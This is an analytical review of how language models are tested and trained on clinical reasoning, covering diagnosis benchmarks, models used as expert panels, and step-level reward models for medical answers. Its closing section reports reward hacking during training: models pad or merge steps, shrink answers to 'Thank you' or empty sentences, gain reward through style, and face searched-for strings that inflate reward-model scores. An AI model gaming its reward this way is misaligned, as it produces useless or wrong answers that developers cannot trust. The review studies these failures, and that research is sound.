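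These results also complicate the idea that reasoning at length makes models overcommit. With extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave far more non-zero ratings, but GPT-5.2 gave slightly fewer. GPT-5.2 performed about equally well with and without it, while Claude ranked the diagnoses significantly worse over the course of a case when it reasoned.

Response style probably doesn't fully explain the models' weaker performance. The two doctors' final rankings correlated with each other at 0.766, while the best model's correlated with the consensus at 0.634. This comparison rests on just two doctors at one hospital, but it doesn't depend on what anyone meant by +2. The ratings can't be compared in the same way because the paper gives no kappa for the doctors, who chose exactly the same number only 52.6% of the time.

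All eight models also became less accurate as they received more evidence, though o4-mini barely declined. GPT-5.2 put the right diagnosis first in 73% of cases at the first finding and 71% at the third, while Phi-4 fell from 68% to 54%. Mehandru and colleagues think early mistakes carried forward. The decline would also fit McCoy's view that models overreact to weak findings.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest that the models' problem lies in how they update their beliefs and may not be a lack of medical knowledge. Their own results make this less convincing. To test knowledge, they also gave the models all the evidence at once and asked for a diagnosis. Seven of the eight models did worse on this than when they worked through the same case step by step, although some of the differences were small. So most models did not struggle most with the step-by-step version, though it let them write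 brief reasons, which may have helped.

In another test, the researchers showed the models the doctors' reasons for their ratings. GPT-5.2 Thinking's accuracy rose from 70% to 88% when it saw all the reasons. But some reasons nearly gave away the answer. In one, a doctor explained why pulmonary embolism was the least likely diagnosis on the list. Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons may have helped by pointing models to the relevant diagnosis rather than by improving their reasoning.

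### Staged cases and a composite score

In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Arya Rao and colleagues at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, tested whether models could handle a case from the first complaint to treatment. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that the researchers gave 21 models 29 published cases in stages between January and December 2025, and that medical students marked the answers against the MSD Manual, a standard reference work. Because the cases were published, some models may have seen them in training.

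Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* reports that the language models tested named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but failed more than 80% of the time when asked for a differential diagnosis. Marc Succi, the senior author, told TechTarget that models do best when they have all the information, "like an open book test".

The marking partly explains the contrast between differential and final diagnosis. The failure rate gives no partial credit, as the website Peter Attia MD notes. Suppose the key for a case lists five diagnoses and a model has an independent 70% chance of naming each one. It will name all five only 17% of the time and fail the other 83%, even though it names most of them on average. A final diagnosis is usually a single item, so this rule affects it much less.

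The models also received the next stage's information even after failing a stage. This keeps one early mistake from spoiling every later mark, but it means the 90% figure doesn't measure how often a model would reach the diagnosis by itself. A doctor who never thinks of a pulmonary embolism may never order the scan that reveals it, whereas a model in this test would be shown the result anyway.

Rao and colleagues combined five domains of performance, including differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, into a score called PrIME-LLM. According to HealthDay's summary, they plotted a model's accuracy in each domain along one of five spokes, joined the points to form a polygon and measured its area as a share of the maximum. Succi said they did not use an average because it "can hide a model that performs very badly in one of those domains".

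With equally spaced spokes, the area of the triangle between two neighbouring spokes is proportional to the product of their accuracies. If the accuracies are $a_1$ to $a_5$, the score is therefore

$$\frac{a_1a_2 + a_2a_3 + a_3a_4 + a_4a_5 + a_5a_1}{5}.$$

Four invented models with the same average accuracy show how it behaves.

| Accuracy in the five areas, in order around the polygon | Average | Polygon score |
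|---|---|---|
| 80%, 80%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 80% | 64% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 100%, 0% | 80% | 60% |
| 100%, 100%, 100%, 50%, 50% | 80% | 65% |
| 100%, 50%, 100%, 50%, 100% | 80% | 60% |

A model that fails one area completely scores only four points lower than a perfectly balanced one, so a weak area is almost as hard to see in the polygon as in an average. The score also depends on the order of the spokes, which has no medical meaning. The last two models have the same set of accuracies, but the one whose weak areas are next to each other scores five points higher than the other, and also scores higher than the balanced model.

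The formula also gives every model a score below its raw accuracy. For a balanced model, the score is the square of its accuracy. The 21 models had raw accuracies of 81% to 90%, which would be 66% to 81% when squared. Their composite scores ranged from 64% for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 78% for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Most of the drop from accuracy to composite score therefore comes from multiplying percentages, not from uneven performance. Reporting the five accuracies separately, or just the lowest one, would have shown a weak area more clearly.

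Reasoning models did better than other models on these cases, but not on the emergency records. Mehandru and colleagues point out this difference and suggest that the advantage may not hold outside structured textbook problems.

### Models in place of the expert panel

Recruiting 15 or more clinicians for each test takes effort, so some researchers have tried using language models as the panel. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, Hudon, Phan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write a 32-question test on heart and lung problems. The research team included Bernard Charlin, who helped invent the format. The panel consisted of ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot, each used once with the students' course notes and once without. Twenty-five second-year medical students in Montreal then took the test as an anonymous practice exercise.

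The students averaged 22.8 out of 32. Their answers correlated at 0.64 with those of the models that had the course notes, and at 0.41 with those of the models that didn't. Hudon and colleagues concluded that models given the notes can reliably simulate expert reasoning, but the study can't show this because no human expert answered the questions. We should expect students and models that have read the same notes to agree, whether or not an experienced cardiologist would agree with them.

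The results for individual questions also suggest problems with the test. All 25 students got full marks on four questions, including one on whether a chest X-ray helps to distinguish pneumonia from bronchitis. But they averaged only 0.15 on how a normal oxygen level affects the hypothesis of severe pneumonia needing hospital care, which it would usually make less likely. Nearly all the students may have misjudged this question, or the models' key may have been wrong, and only human experts could have settled which. The reported reliability of 0.76 is also doubtful, since the published spread of scores implies about 0.65.

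Hudon and colleagues considered six models enough because they differed in design, but the six were only three products, each used twice. Copilot ran on OpenAI's models, so four of the six sets of answers came from the same company's technology, which also generated the questions. Disagreement among 15 doctors reflects differences in their training and patients, whereas two copies of one model may disagree only because one was given the lecture notes.

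Language models have shown moderate agreement with human panels. *Performance of large language models in ambiguous treatment scenarios* tested models on questions about early breast cancer that an international expert panel had voted on in 2025. The models' first choice matched the panel's 54% to 64% of the time. On questions with more than two options, their top two choices included the panel's answer 77% to 89% of the time. Models may be useful for suggesting plausible answers, but as scorers they would often give the full mark to the wrong one.

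A panel of models is even riskier when the candidate is also a model, because mistakes they share are scored as correct. Suppose six models set the key, and each treats a red herring as significant 90% of the time, as in McCoy's study. Even if their mistakes were independent, all six would be wrong on 53% of the red herrings ($0.9^6$). On those questions, a candidate who correctly answered 0 would get no credit, while a model with the same fault could get full marks. Models trained on similar text probably share more mistakes than that, which would push the figure closer to 90%.

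## Step-by-step rewards for medical language models

To reward a medical model for its reasoning, developers need a way to score each step. Human experts can judge the steps, or a second language model can judge them against a rubric or guideline. Developers can also score a step without medical judgment, by measuring how often the model reaches the right answer when it continues from that step.

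### Three ways to label a step

Experts give the most direct labels, but their time is expensive. Lightman and colleagues used human labels for mathematics, but medical teams have mostly asked doctors to check a sample of machine-made labels or to correct errors that a machine had inserted.

A judging model costs far less, but its labels depend on the material it is given. On MedThink-Bench, a judging model's scores closely matched the experts' only when it had an expert's list of the necessary steps. Developers without such lists can give the model guideline passages or a rubric instead.

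Sampling continuations needs only an answer key. The model takes a partly written solution that ends with the step in question and finishes it $N$ times. The label is the share of continuations whose answer $a_j$ matches the reference answer $a^*$:

$$\text{label} = \frac{\text{number of continuations with } a_j = a^*}{N}.$$

If 6 of 8 continuations are right, the step scores 0.75. A more lenient version gives full credit if even one continuation succeeds.

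A model assessing the woman who became breathless after her knee replacement might falsely write that her oxygen level is normal. The operation and the swollen calf still point to a clot, so six of eight continuations might still diagnose pulmonary embolism, giving the false step a score of 0.75. A stronger model would recover from the error more often and give the same false statement a higher score, so the label still partly measures whether the final diagnosis is correct.

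The lenient version is worse on multiple-choice questions. If a step is so unhelpful that the model can only guess among four options, at least one of eight guesses will be right 90% of the time ($1 - 0.75^8$), and the step will count as correct.

Sound steps can also score badly. In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) describe a model's reasoning about a woman with an overactive thyroid, bulging eyes and double vision. The first two steps correctly linked her eye symptoms to thyroid disease, but a later step went wrong. Continuations from the two good steps almost never reached the right answer, so those steps scored 0 and 0.125.

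The method could still detect a harmful step if developers looked at changes in the label instead of its level, but they would need many more than eight continuations to do so reliably. If 90% of continuations succeed before the false statement about oxygen and 75% succeed after it, the drop is evidence of the damage. With only eight continuations, though, chance typically moves a label of 0.75 by about 0.15 in either direction, as much as the drop itself.

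### Checking steps against guidelines

Yun and colleagues built Med-PRM, a process reward model, to avoid these problems. They had a small Llama model write 16 solutions to each of about 11,700 medical questions. For each question, a search system found relevant passages in clinical guidelines, textbooks and other reference works. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash used these passages to mark each step of the solutions right or wrong, for about $20 in total. The team trained Med-PRM on these marks.

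To check the labels, two senior medical students marked 180 steps, and a physician reviewed their marks and settled disagreements. Yun and colleagues report how well each kind of machine label correlated with the final human marks, but not how often the students agreed.

| Source of the label | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with guideline passages | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Share of continuations that succeed | 0.64 | 0.34 |
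| At least one continuation succeeds | 0.70 | 0.31 |

The "harder" questions were those the Llama model answered correctly less than 10% of the time. Eight ordinary attempts at such a question would produce fewer than one correct answer on average, so even good steps would usually score zero. The 180 steps came from only six questions, so the correlations are rough, but the difference on harder questions is large.

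The judge's labels also depended on the outcome. Its instructions included the correct answer, described the solutions as wrong, and required a score of zero for any explanation that didn't match that answer. The judge could therefore mark down sensible steps towards diagnosing a common disease, as Uesato and colleagues' rule would.

Med-PRM's scoring most resembles that of a patient management problem, because it marks every step and weights them all equally. But a solution's overall score is that of its lowest-scoring step, so a model can't raise the score by adding steps. The drawback is that a trivial slip can lower a solution's score as much as a dangerous one.

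Yun and colleagues measured the benefit only on final answers. They had the Llama model answer each question 64 times and used different methods to choose among the answers. The results are averages over seven tests.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A single answer | 64.8% |
| Majority vote | 70.0% |
| Reward model trained on the share of successful continuations | 69.0% |
| Reward model trained on whether any continuation succeeds | 67.5% |
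| Med-PRM | 72.4% |

The reward models trained on continuations did worse than majority voting. Med-PRM did better than majority voting, but by much less than its headline gain of "up to 13.50%" suggests. The largest gain in the detailed results is 13.7 percentage points, for a medical model called Meerkat. Majority voting alone accounted for 9.4 of those points, and Med-PRM added 4.3.

There is less evidence that Med-PRM's scores are useful for training. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on the solutions that Med-PRM ranked highest, its average accuracy on single answers to MedQA, a set of US licensing-exam questions, fell from 68.8% to 67.2%. With voting among 64 answers, the fine-tuned model scored 0.2 percentage points higher than the original in a plain majority vote and 0.9 points higher when the votes were weighted by Med-PRM.

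### Whether reward models notice clinical errors

A reward model that helps choose right answers may still miss clinical mistakes. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MedPRMBench* by planting errors in correct reasoning. They defined 14 types of error, including inventing a finding, skipping a prerequisite and leaving out a safety check. In one example, the altered reasoning includes an invented blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still identifies the right tumour.

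The test set contains 6,500 questions and 113,910 labelled steps. Language models inserted the errors, and 86 physicians from large Chinese hospitals reviewed them. On a sample of 1,000 cases, two physicians working independently agreed on 84.7% of the steps (kappa 0.69). This is reasonable agreement for medicine, and the check covered far more steps than Yun and colleagues' did.

However, the researchers accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it. They discarded 1,600 of the 14,982 candidate cases for lack of that support. Some of the rejected corrections may have been wrong, but the rule also removes errors that only doctors detect, and those are the errors a test of models most needs to include.

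The main score combines how well a model identifies wrong steps and how well it identifies correct ones, so false alarms lower it.

| Model | Wrong steps caught | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.5% | 73.7% |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 56.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 85.7% | 39.0% |
| Reward model trained on MedPRMBench data | 75.7% | 86.6% |

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, caught more errors than any other model in this table because it flagged nearly every step as wrong, including 84% of the correct ones. Med-PRM also often flagged correct steps as errors. The general models in the table are no longer the latest, so current ones may do better.

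Zheng and colleagues' reward model detected 97.5% of incorrect numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of skipped prerequisites. An incorrect number appears in the text, but detecting a missing check requires knowing that the case called for one. Training on examples with missing safety checks raised detection of these errors by 20 percentage points, so developers can partly fix this weakness. The weakness matters to anyone who wants to reward critical decisions, as key-feature examinations do, because omitting a critical step is a common way to fail a case.

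MedPRMBench's scoring is closer to that of a patient management problem, since each step counts equally. The researchers graded the errors by severity, but 97% of the altered solutions in the test set fell into the top two of four grades, so the grades hardly separate serious mistakes from minor ones.

Physicians' corrections to the training data improved the reward model. Without them, the share of errors it caught fell by about 6.6 percentage points, and it wrongly flagged errors in 5.6% of fully correct solutions, up from 2.1%.

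Zheng and colleagues' reward model was good at finding errors but not much help in choosing answers. When they used it to weight the votes among 64 answers, it beat an ordinary majority vote by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. When it chose an answer by itself, it did worse than the majority vote in five of six comparisons. Med-PRM had a much lower error-detection score but beat the majority vote by 2.4 points in Yun and colleagues' tests. The tests differed, so this comparison is only suggestive. One possible explanation is that Med-PRM's labels contained information about the final answer, which would help it choose answers more than find bad steps.

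### Labels that depend on a reference answer

Other systems tie their labels more openly to a known answer. In *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier, Med-TIV, that can search medical texts while it reads a solution. Med-PRM receives all its passages at the start, but Med-TIV can check one claim, read the result and then search for something else. It writes a critique and decides whether the solution contains any error.

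The researchers trained Med-TIV without step labels, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries each problem several times and the attempts that earn more reward become more likely. Med-TIV earned a reward when its verdict matched the label for the whole solution and its output followed the required format. The reward did not directly grade the searches or the critique, so this was outcome supervision of the verifier.

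The labels came from Yun and colleagues' data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call them human-annotated, but Yun and colleagues describe human marks for only 180 steps. The whole-solution labels probably recorded whether the final answer matched the exam's key. If so, solutions that reached the right answer through bad reasoning would have trained the verifier to approve such reasoning.

In principle, a single error fails the whole solution under Med-TIV's rule, much as a dangerous choice loses all marks in key-feature examinations. But nobody selected the critical steps, so an unimportant error counts as much as a dangerous one. The researchers measured final-answer accuracy, which rose in relative terms by 23.5% on MedQA and 32.0% on a harder test, compared with a small model answering alone. These increases include whatever the model would have gained from voting among up to 32 answers without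 a verifier.

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for individual steps in its reasoning about medical images. The judge, GPT-5-mini, received a reference answer and reference reasoning. It credited a step that agreed with the reference reasoning or helped to reach the answer, and mentioning the right answer counted as helping. A model could therefore earn credit for sound reasoning that differed from the reference, but also for a lucky guess stated early.

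Every step counted, as in a patient management problem, but when the final answer was wrong, earlier mistakes received larger penalties. A bad first step received about 2.7 times the penalty of a bad last step. Bad steps that led to a right answer did not receive this extra penalty. Jung and colleagues report that the share of early reasoning failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, and that their judge agreed substantially with human raters. Final answers also improved. The best of their four models raised its average score across five sets of unfamiliar questions from 26.7% to 30.7%.

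*Med-R³* (2025) is closer to the script concordance test. Part of its reward measures how similar a model's reasoning is to reasoning that a commercial language model wrote for the same question, so that single commercial model takes the place of the test's expert panel. Another part depends on how completely the reasoning covers the relevant medical concepts, which brings back credit for thoroughness.

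### Rewarding the use of evidence

*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, July 2026) takes its rubric from evidence-based medicine, which teaches doctors to ask a clear question, acquire evidence, appraise it, apply it to the patient and assess the result. The researchers worked with clinicians to turn these five activities into 26 yes-or-no criteria, then reduced them to 15. Here is one criterion for each activity.

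| Activity | To meet the criterion, the model must |
|---|---|
| Ask | narrow the problem to a specific question before searching or answering |
| Acquire | search for something that it doesn't know and that could affect the answer |
| Appraise | report what a cited passage says without reversing or stretching it |
| Apply | explain why the evidence fits this patient |
| Assess | name a tempting wrong answer and explain why it fails |

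To choose the 15 criteria, the researchers had a language model score 300 solutions. They then merged criteria that nearly always gave the same result and dropped any that almost every solution met or failed. Examiners also avoid questions that everyone answers correctly, but if a training reward omits a criterion that almost every solution meets, the model could lose that good habit without lowering its step reward.

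During training, the model can search a medical library several times before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judges each step using only the criteria relevant to it. For example, it checks whether the first step has a clear question and whether the model needed the information it searched for.

It would be unfair to compare a first search with a final answer, because different criteria apply and the model knows more by the end. Zhang, Sun and colleagues therefore compare steps taken from similar states. The model attempts each question eight times. All eight first steps form one group, and later steps belong together if the model had just read similar search results. If $r$ is a step's rubric score, its advantage is

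$$A_{\text{step}} = \frac{r - \text{group average}}{\text{group standard deviation}}.$$

The training signal adds a small part of this to a similar comparison of final answers:

$$A = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,A_{\text{step}}.$$

Suppose two of the eight first steps meet three criteria, four meet two, and two meet one. The average is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the best steps have an advantage of +1.41 and the worst have −1.41. If half the attempts reach the right answer, $A_{\text{answer}}$ is +1 for those and −1 for the rest. If a failed attempt began with one of the best first steps, that step gets $-1 + 0.07 = -0.93$. If it began with one of the worst, the step gets −1.07.

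The final answer therefore has the most influence whenever some attempts succeed and others fail. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, the model learns only from the step scores. The step scores may help most in these cases, although the study doesn't test this.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models and tested them on seven sets of medical questions.

| Training | Smaller model | Larger model |
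|---|---|---|
| None, but with search | 38.6% | 52.5% |
| Rewards for final answers | 41.0% | 56.5% |
| Plus one rubric score for the whole attempt | 41.5% | 56.8% |
| Plus rubric scores for each step | 47.8% | 61.2% |

The same rubric helped much more when each step received its own score. With a single score for the whole attempt, a good early search could lose credit because the model later misread the evidence.

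The benefit of step rewards depended on the models' earlier training and on the test. More than half of the larger model's gain over final-answer rewards came from one set of questions about medical calculations, and its accuracy on another set fell. When both models first learned to imitate a stronger model's solutions, step rewards added only 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points over final-answer rewards.

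Rubric scores also rose, by an average of 15.5 percentage points for the larger model. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because training rewarded higher rubric scores. The main paper doesn't report how often the judge agreed with clinicians. It shows five pairs of example responses, but the researchers chose good ones from the trained model and poorer ones from the untrained model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors and exploitation as they depend less on independent evidence.

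FaithMed gives credit for every step, as patient management problems do, and many of its criteria are met by recognisable sentences, as on the R-IDEA scale for doctors' notes. The criterion about tempting wrong answers requires the model to visibly revise its answer, so a model that goes straight to the right diagnosis fails it, and one that invents a false start can pass.

### Paying a model to ask questions

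These systems mostly start from a complete description of the patient. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) studies models that have to gather the information themselves. The three simulated tasks are diagnosing chest or abdominal pain, choosing a dose of a blood thinner, and deciding whether to renew a prescription. When deciding whether to renew a blood pressure drug, for example, the model can ask about kidney function, dehydration or side effects before it commits to an action.

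Each action has a value that depends on the patient's hidden condition, and each question the model asks subtracts 0.03 from that value. An action worth 0.90 taken after three questions yields $0.90 - 3(0.03) = 0.81$. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they could calculate the best sequence of questions exactly.

They compared rewarding this result alone with adding credit for informative questions. The simulation calculates how uncertain the patient's condition is before and after each answer, using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty that is zero when only one possibility remains. If $H_{t-1}$ and $H_t$ are the entropies before and after question $t$, the training reward is

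$$R = \text{result} + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the credit. No question is compulsory, so the model gets no credit for checking kidney function unless the answer reduces uncertainty.

The scheme needs no human labels or judging model. It most resembles a patient management problem, with a penalty for every question and credit for any question that narrows the possibilities. It resists padding with extra questions better than the old examinations did, because when the credits are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the starting uncertainty minus the final uncertainty. Irrelevant questions therefore earn no credit, and the total credit is limited.

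This also makes the credit less step-by-step than it looks, because the model receives a single total for the whole conversation, which doesn't show which question helped.

The formula can also penalise a good question. Suppose the findings so far put the chance of an emergency at 5%, and the answer to the next question raises it to 50%. The diagnosis is now less certain, so the model loses credit for asking the question that revealed the danger. A question's credit is never negative when averaged over all possible answers, but the model can lose credit in the rare cases where the patient most needs the question to be asked.

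Murphy and Saenz tested every version on the result alone, without the extra credit. They trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google. For the prescription task, they first trained it to imitate good conversations.

| Task and training | Average result | Result in high-risk patients | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis: result only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 1.8 |
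| Diagnosis: result and credit for questions | 0.313 | 0.157 | 2.1 |
| Prescriptions: imitation only | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| Prescriptions: then result only | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| Prescriptions: then result and credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

Credit for questions improved diagnosis, most clearly among 35 patients at moderate risk. The model made 12 attempts at each case. Averaged over three training runs, at least one attempt came close to the best possible result in 67% of cases with credit for questions, compared with 38% with rewards for the result alone. The gain in the average result was smaller, and the ranges across runs overlapped.

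The diagnosis test included only two high-risk patients, so the study can't show that the credit protects patients in an emergency. The model still averaged about two questions per patient, while the best procedure requires nearly four. In one abdominal emergency, the model trained on results alone most often asked one question and admitted the patient, when the best procedure was to gather four findings and start emergency treatment.

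In the prescription task, reinforcement learning improved the average result by making the model ask fewer questions, but with or without the credit, the model lost most of what it had learned from imitation about high-risk patients. Early in training, the version with credit still did well with these patients (0.205, against −0.007 without credit), but the advantage disappeared as training continued. There were only seven high-risk patients, and each version was trained only once.

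The strength of the credit, $\lambda$, matters a great deal in the dosing task. A useful question there reduces entropy by about 0.33, so it receives a credit of about $0.33\lambda$, against a penalty of 0.03.

| $\lambda$ | Credit for a useful question | Questions asked | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

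Murphy and Saenz describe 0.1 as the best-calibrated setting because the model's average is close to the best procedure's, about 2.8 questions. That average is misleading, though, because the model asked just one question in 62% of conversations and so must have averaged more than five in the rest, when only six findings were available. It seems to have learned to ask either too few questions or nearly all of them. Its results were also slightly worse than without the credit. Murphy and Saenz point out that asking questions could help only a little in this task, since even the best procedure beat the best fixed dose by only 0.075.

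Murphy and Saenz also tried to fix a diagnostic model that had seen too few emergencies during imitation training. When they gave the model credit for its questions, it avoided the worst decisions more often, and its average result in 14 high-risk patients rose from −0.285 to 0.092. But with 12 attempts per patient, it came close to the best result at least once for only 14% of these patients, down from 100%.

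The simulations are much simpler than real care, since every finding is either present or absent and patients always answer accurately. No clinical experts validated the values the researchers gave to each action. Murphy and Saenz acknowledge that their reward gives credit for questions that reduce uncertainty without affecting treatment. They suggest rewarding a question for its chance of changing the best action, or requiring specific evidence before the model acts. Either change would bring the reward closer to a key-feature examination, because a question about kidney function would earn credit when the answer could change the prescription.

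## How models exploit step-by-step rewards in training

A process reward model that is good at choosing among finished answers can still be a bad training signal. When a developer uses it to choose, its mistakes matter only if the pool contains an answer that it overrates. In training, every update makes high-scoring answers more likely, so overrated answers become more common.

Suppose one response in 1,000 contains an empty phrase that earns too high a score. A pool of eight responses will include the phrase less than 1% of the time. But if each training update multiplies the odds of the phrase by 1.5, it will appear in about 5% of responses after ten updates and 77% after twenty.

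In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used one reward model, trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels, both to select answers and to train another model. When used to choose among 1,024 answers to competition mathematics problems, it picked a correct answer 62.6% of the time, against 57.4% for a majority vote. The researchers then used its step scores as rewards to train a mathematics model, adding the scores together. Training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five tests, down from 39.5% before training.

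### Adding up the step scores

In standard reinforcement learning, a step's value is its own score plus the scores of the steps after it, so a response can earn more by being longer. Four invented solutions show how much the reward depends on how a developer combines the scores.

| Solution | Sum | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sound steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Nine sound steps at 0.9 and one bad step at 0.2 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |
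| Four sound steps at 0.9 and one sound but difficult step at 0.7 | 4.3 | 0.86 | 0.7 |
| One empty step at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Summing the step rewards gives the solution with a serious error nearly twice the score of the first solution, which has none. Patient management problems had the same fault, since candidates could make up for a missed essential step by doing more of everything else.

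Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) documented an early case in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a small Qwen model with a reward of 5 for a correct final answer and up to 1 for each step, so six empty steps at 0.9 brought more reward than a correct answer. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9, then steps containing only a single word or an emoji. The emoji scored only 0.2, but that still raised the total. The whole response scored 146, about as much as 29 correct answers.

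The way the researchers labeled steps probably contributed. They counted a step as correct if at least one of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. An empty step passes this test because it doesn't stop the model from solving the problem afterwards.

Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. The first, which they call Clip, subtracts a threshold from each score and reduces anything above zero to zero. With a threshold of 0.8, a step at 0.9 earns nothing and a step at 0.2 loses 0.6, so padding no longer pays. The second, Delta, rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next one's. When these differences are added up, the intermediate scores cancel:

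$$(r_1 - r_2) + (r_2 - r_3) + \dots + r_{K-1} = r_1.$$

The total can't exceed the score of the first step, however many steps follow.

| Reward in training | Accuracy on competition mathematics |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Final answer | 30.6% |
| Final answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
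| Final answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% comes from early in training, before the model's performance fell further. The repairs removed the damage, but the best version beat the final-answer reward alone by less than one percentage point.

More obvious remedies worked less well. If a developer subtracts 0.1 for every step, a padding step scored at 0.9 still adds 0.8 to the total. Averaging the scores stops the total from growing, but a model can still raise a flawed solution's average by adding easy steps. When Gao and colleagues built artificial solutions with repeated text, these could score higher than the correct solution under either remedy.

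### Taking the lowest score

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest score. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a response of $n$ steps, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Each step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. In the table of invented solutions, this rule correctly scores the first solution far above the one with the serious error. It also kept Cheng and colleagues' training stable for more than 200 updates.

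The other two rows show a drawback of the rule. A sound solution with one difficult step scores 0.7, because the reward model assigns lower confidence to that step. The empty step scores 0.95, higher than every real solution. Training with this rule therefore rewards a model for writing little and avoiding anything that might be wrong. In medicine, that could discourage it from raising a rare but dangerous diagnosis.

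At about update 270, the process reward for Cheng and colleagues' model rose while its accuracy on the training problems fell sharply. Its responses had shrunk to "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The same thing happened in all their experiments that used process rewards alone. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so a polite opening gets the same score whether or not a solution follows.

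Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, got a similar result with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a widely used reward model. They trained a small model on problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and its only reward was the lowest score the reward model gave to any step. Within 100 updates the reward reached its maximum of 1.0, and accuracy fell to zero. The small model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, just as a script concordance candidate who always answers 0 never makes an extreme mistake.

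Yun and colleagues' Med-PRM also rates an answer by its lowest step score, but mainly to choose among finished medical answers. The weakness matters much less there, because the answers come from an ordinary model and are unlikely to include an empty one.

### Changing the number of steps

A model can also exploit any rule that depends on the number of steps, because it controls where each step ends. In one version of their method, Cheng and colleagues compared each step's reward with the average for other responses to the same problem. This happened to penalise responses with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as a single step.

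Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found that models exploited step-level rewards both by adding trivial steps and by merging steps together. Their reward model writes a short explanation before it judges each step. In one experiment, 40% of the reward was the share of steps judged correct, and the rest depended on whether the reward model accepted the final answer. The trained model began to split simple arithmetic into tiny operations. A problem that had taken it 19 steps at update 80 took 39 at update 270. Splitting increases the reward because it raises the share of correct steps. A solution with two bad steps out of ten has 80% correct steps, but adding 20 trivial correct steps raises the share to 93%. In another experiment, the researchers divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the model put entire solutions into a single step.

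Models can also exploit penalties for extra steps. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) describes a reward that penalises a correct solution for using more steps than the shortest correct one. Later in training, the model tended to merge several steps into single paragraphs, which lowered the step count without removing any text.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons why the Chinese company DeepSeek abandoned process reward models while developing its reasoning model. First, it is hard to define a step in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since labels from models may be poor and people can't label enough steps. Third, a learned reward model "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources. The paper adds that DeepSeek's failure doesn't prove that the method can't work.

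### Text that only looks like good reasoning

Tiwari and colleagues also trained a model against a second reward model, Skywork, which estimates the chance of success after each step. The reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. This time the responses were long and elaborate but wrong.

To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had another model rephrase the responses without changing the mathematics.

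| Responses to new problems | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% can't have reflected much real skill either, because nearly all the answers were still wrong. The test was harsh because the small model could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, so the reward model had few correct solutions to reinforce.

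Checks on fixed text had shown little sign of this. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions, the scores from the Qwen reward model and a larger version of Skywork usually changed by less than 0.1. When the researchers tested logic by attaching a solution to the wrong problem, Skywork's score usually fell by about 0.8, while Qwen's hardly changed.

A reward model that resisted one kind of attack could still be vulnerable to another. The researchers searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On new problems, the best string raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.31 to 0.92. It typically consisted of formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The same search failed against the Qwen reward model, but in training that model gave full marks to a single empty sentence.

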